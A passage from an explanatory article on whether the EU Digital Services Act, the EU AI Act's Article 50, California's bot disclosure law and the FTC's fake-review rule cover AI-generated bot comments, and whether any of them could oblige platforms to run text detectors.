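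The assessment must consider how manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", affects the risks (wording reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*). The duty covers bot comments only if they contribute to a listed risk. A campaign like the fake think tank that OpenAI exposed could distort public debate, but a bot that praises posts about A/B testing is a nuisance that a platform could reasonably leave out of the assessment.

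The act also requires platforms to publish reports on their use of automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Hutchinson writes that LinkedIn's latest report showed a significant increase in action against inauthentic activity. But an error rate for automated moderation as a whole wouldn't show how often a text detector mislabels human comments as AI-written.

A platform that demotes a comment for breaking its terms must normally tell the author why, and whether software made the decision. The act exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which would cover much bot spam. LinkedIn could also argue that an AI-assisted comment ranked as "less valuable" hasn't broken any terms, so its author needs no notice. If that argument holds, a platform that allows AI writing can demote it without the notice that a platform banning it would normally have to give.

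The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for misleading users by selling blue verification ticks without properly checking who was behind the accounts. The fine also covered advertising records and researchers' access to data, but not bot comments. In its first report on systemic risks, the Commission found "massive risks" but judged the platforms' handling of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*.

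### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (text on EUR-Lex) mostly binds the companies that make AI systems. Article 50 requires them to put a machine-readable mark on generated text. Makers of systems that interact directly with people must also ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This second duty would probably apply to a company that sells an automatic reply tool in the EU. It applies to a platform only for the platform's own AI, such as the assistant that Meta put into Facebook groups.

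Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union published an amendment that gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking the systems' output. The duty to disclose chatbots still took effect in August because the extension covered only marking. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) refers companies to the Commission's guidelines of 20 July for details.

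These duties formally cover bot comments, but few will be caught in practice. The EU's code of practice exempts texts that are too short for most watermarks, and someone running an open model at home can remove the watermark. Article 50 also requires users of AI to disclose generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A political bot's comments might fall under this rule, but generic praise wouldn't. The rule also exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

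Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*. National authorities enforce most of Article 50, but the July amendment puts the Commission in charge of AI systems built into very large platforms. For those systems, the starting point is the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The duties are four months old, and the deadline for older systems passed three days ago, so there has been little time for enforcement.

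### Two American rules

California's bot law took effect on 1 July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law) prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages, when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) explains that a "bot" under the law is an automated online account. The law therefore doesn't cover a person who pastes in ChatGPT's text. It could cover a bot that poses as a happy customer, but it is unlikely to cover one that posts bland questions to gain followers, unless a prosecutor could link the account to a later sale. The law expressly places no duty on online platforms.

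The section sets no penalty of its own, and it is unclear how often, if ever, California has enforced it. California legislators tried to rewrite the law with *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), but a committee has held the bill since August 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones, under its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule also bans selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence. *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) gives bot-generated followers or views as examples, and the rule's definition of these indicators also includes comments.

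A company that knowingly buys bot comments to make its posts look popular could therefore break the rule, and so could the seller. The FTC says advertising agencies and reputation managers can be liable too. But the LinkedIn account that praised strangers' posts wasn't reviewing a product, and the strangers hadn't paid for its comments. The rule doesn't hold a business responsible for fake reviews just for hosting them.

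On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes as its first public action under the rule. The letters imposed no fines, but the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to explain how they would comply. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) notes that such letters can lead to formal investigations. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, so a hundred fake testimonials could in theory cost more than $5 million.

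### Could any of these laws force a platform to run a detector?

None of the four laws explicitly requires a text detector. The Digital Services Act comes closest, because it obliges the largest platforms to reduce the risks they find. Its list of possible measures includes changing moderation and prominently labelling deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video, but not labelling text.

The Commission can recommend measures, as it did in its guidelines on elections (European Commission, 2024). If a platform's assessment found that bot comments were distorting an election and the platform did little about it, the Commission could demand more. The platform could still choose liveness checks or limits on automated posting instead of a detector.

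An order to scan every comment would also conflict with Article 8 of the act, which rules out any "general obligation to monitor the information" that platforms store, as quoted in the legal commentary *Art 8 DSA No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations* (2025). Recital 30, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, adds that the ban doesn't cover monitoring obligations "in a specific case". The Commission might therefore have more room to demand text checks on a known bot network than on all comments.

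Article 8 limits only what authorities can demand. A platform may still choose to scan every comment, and Reddit applies automated enforcement against hate and violence to all English text on its site.
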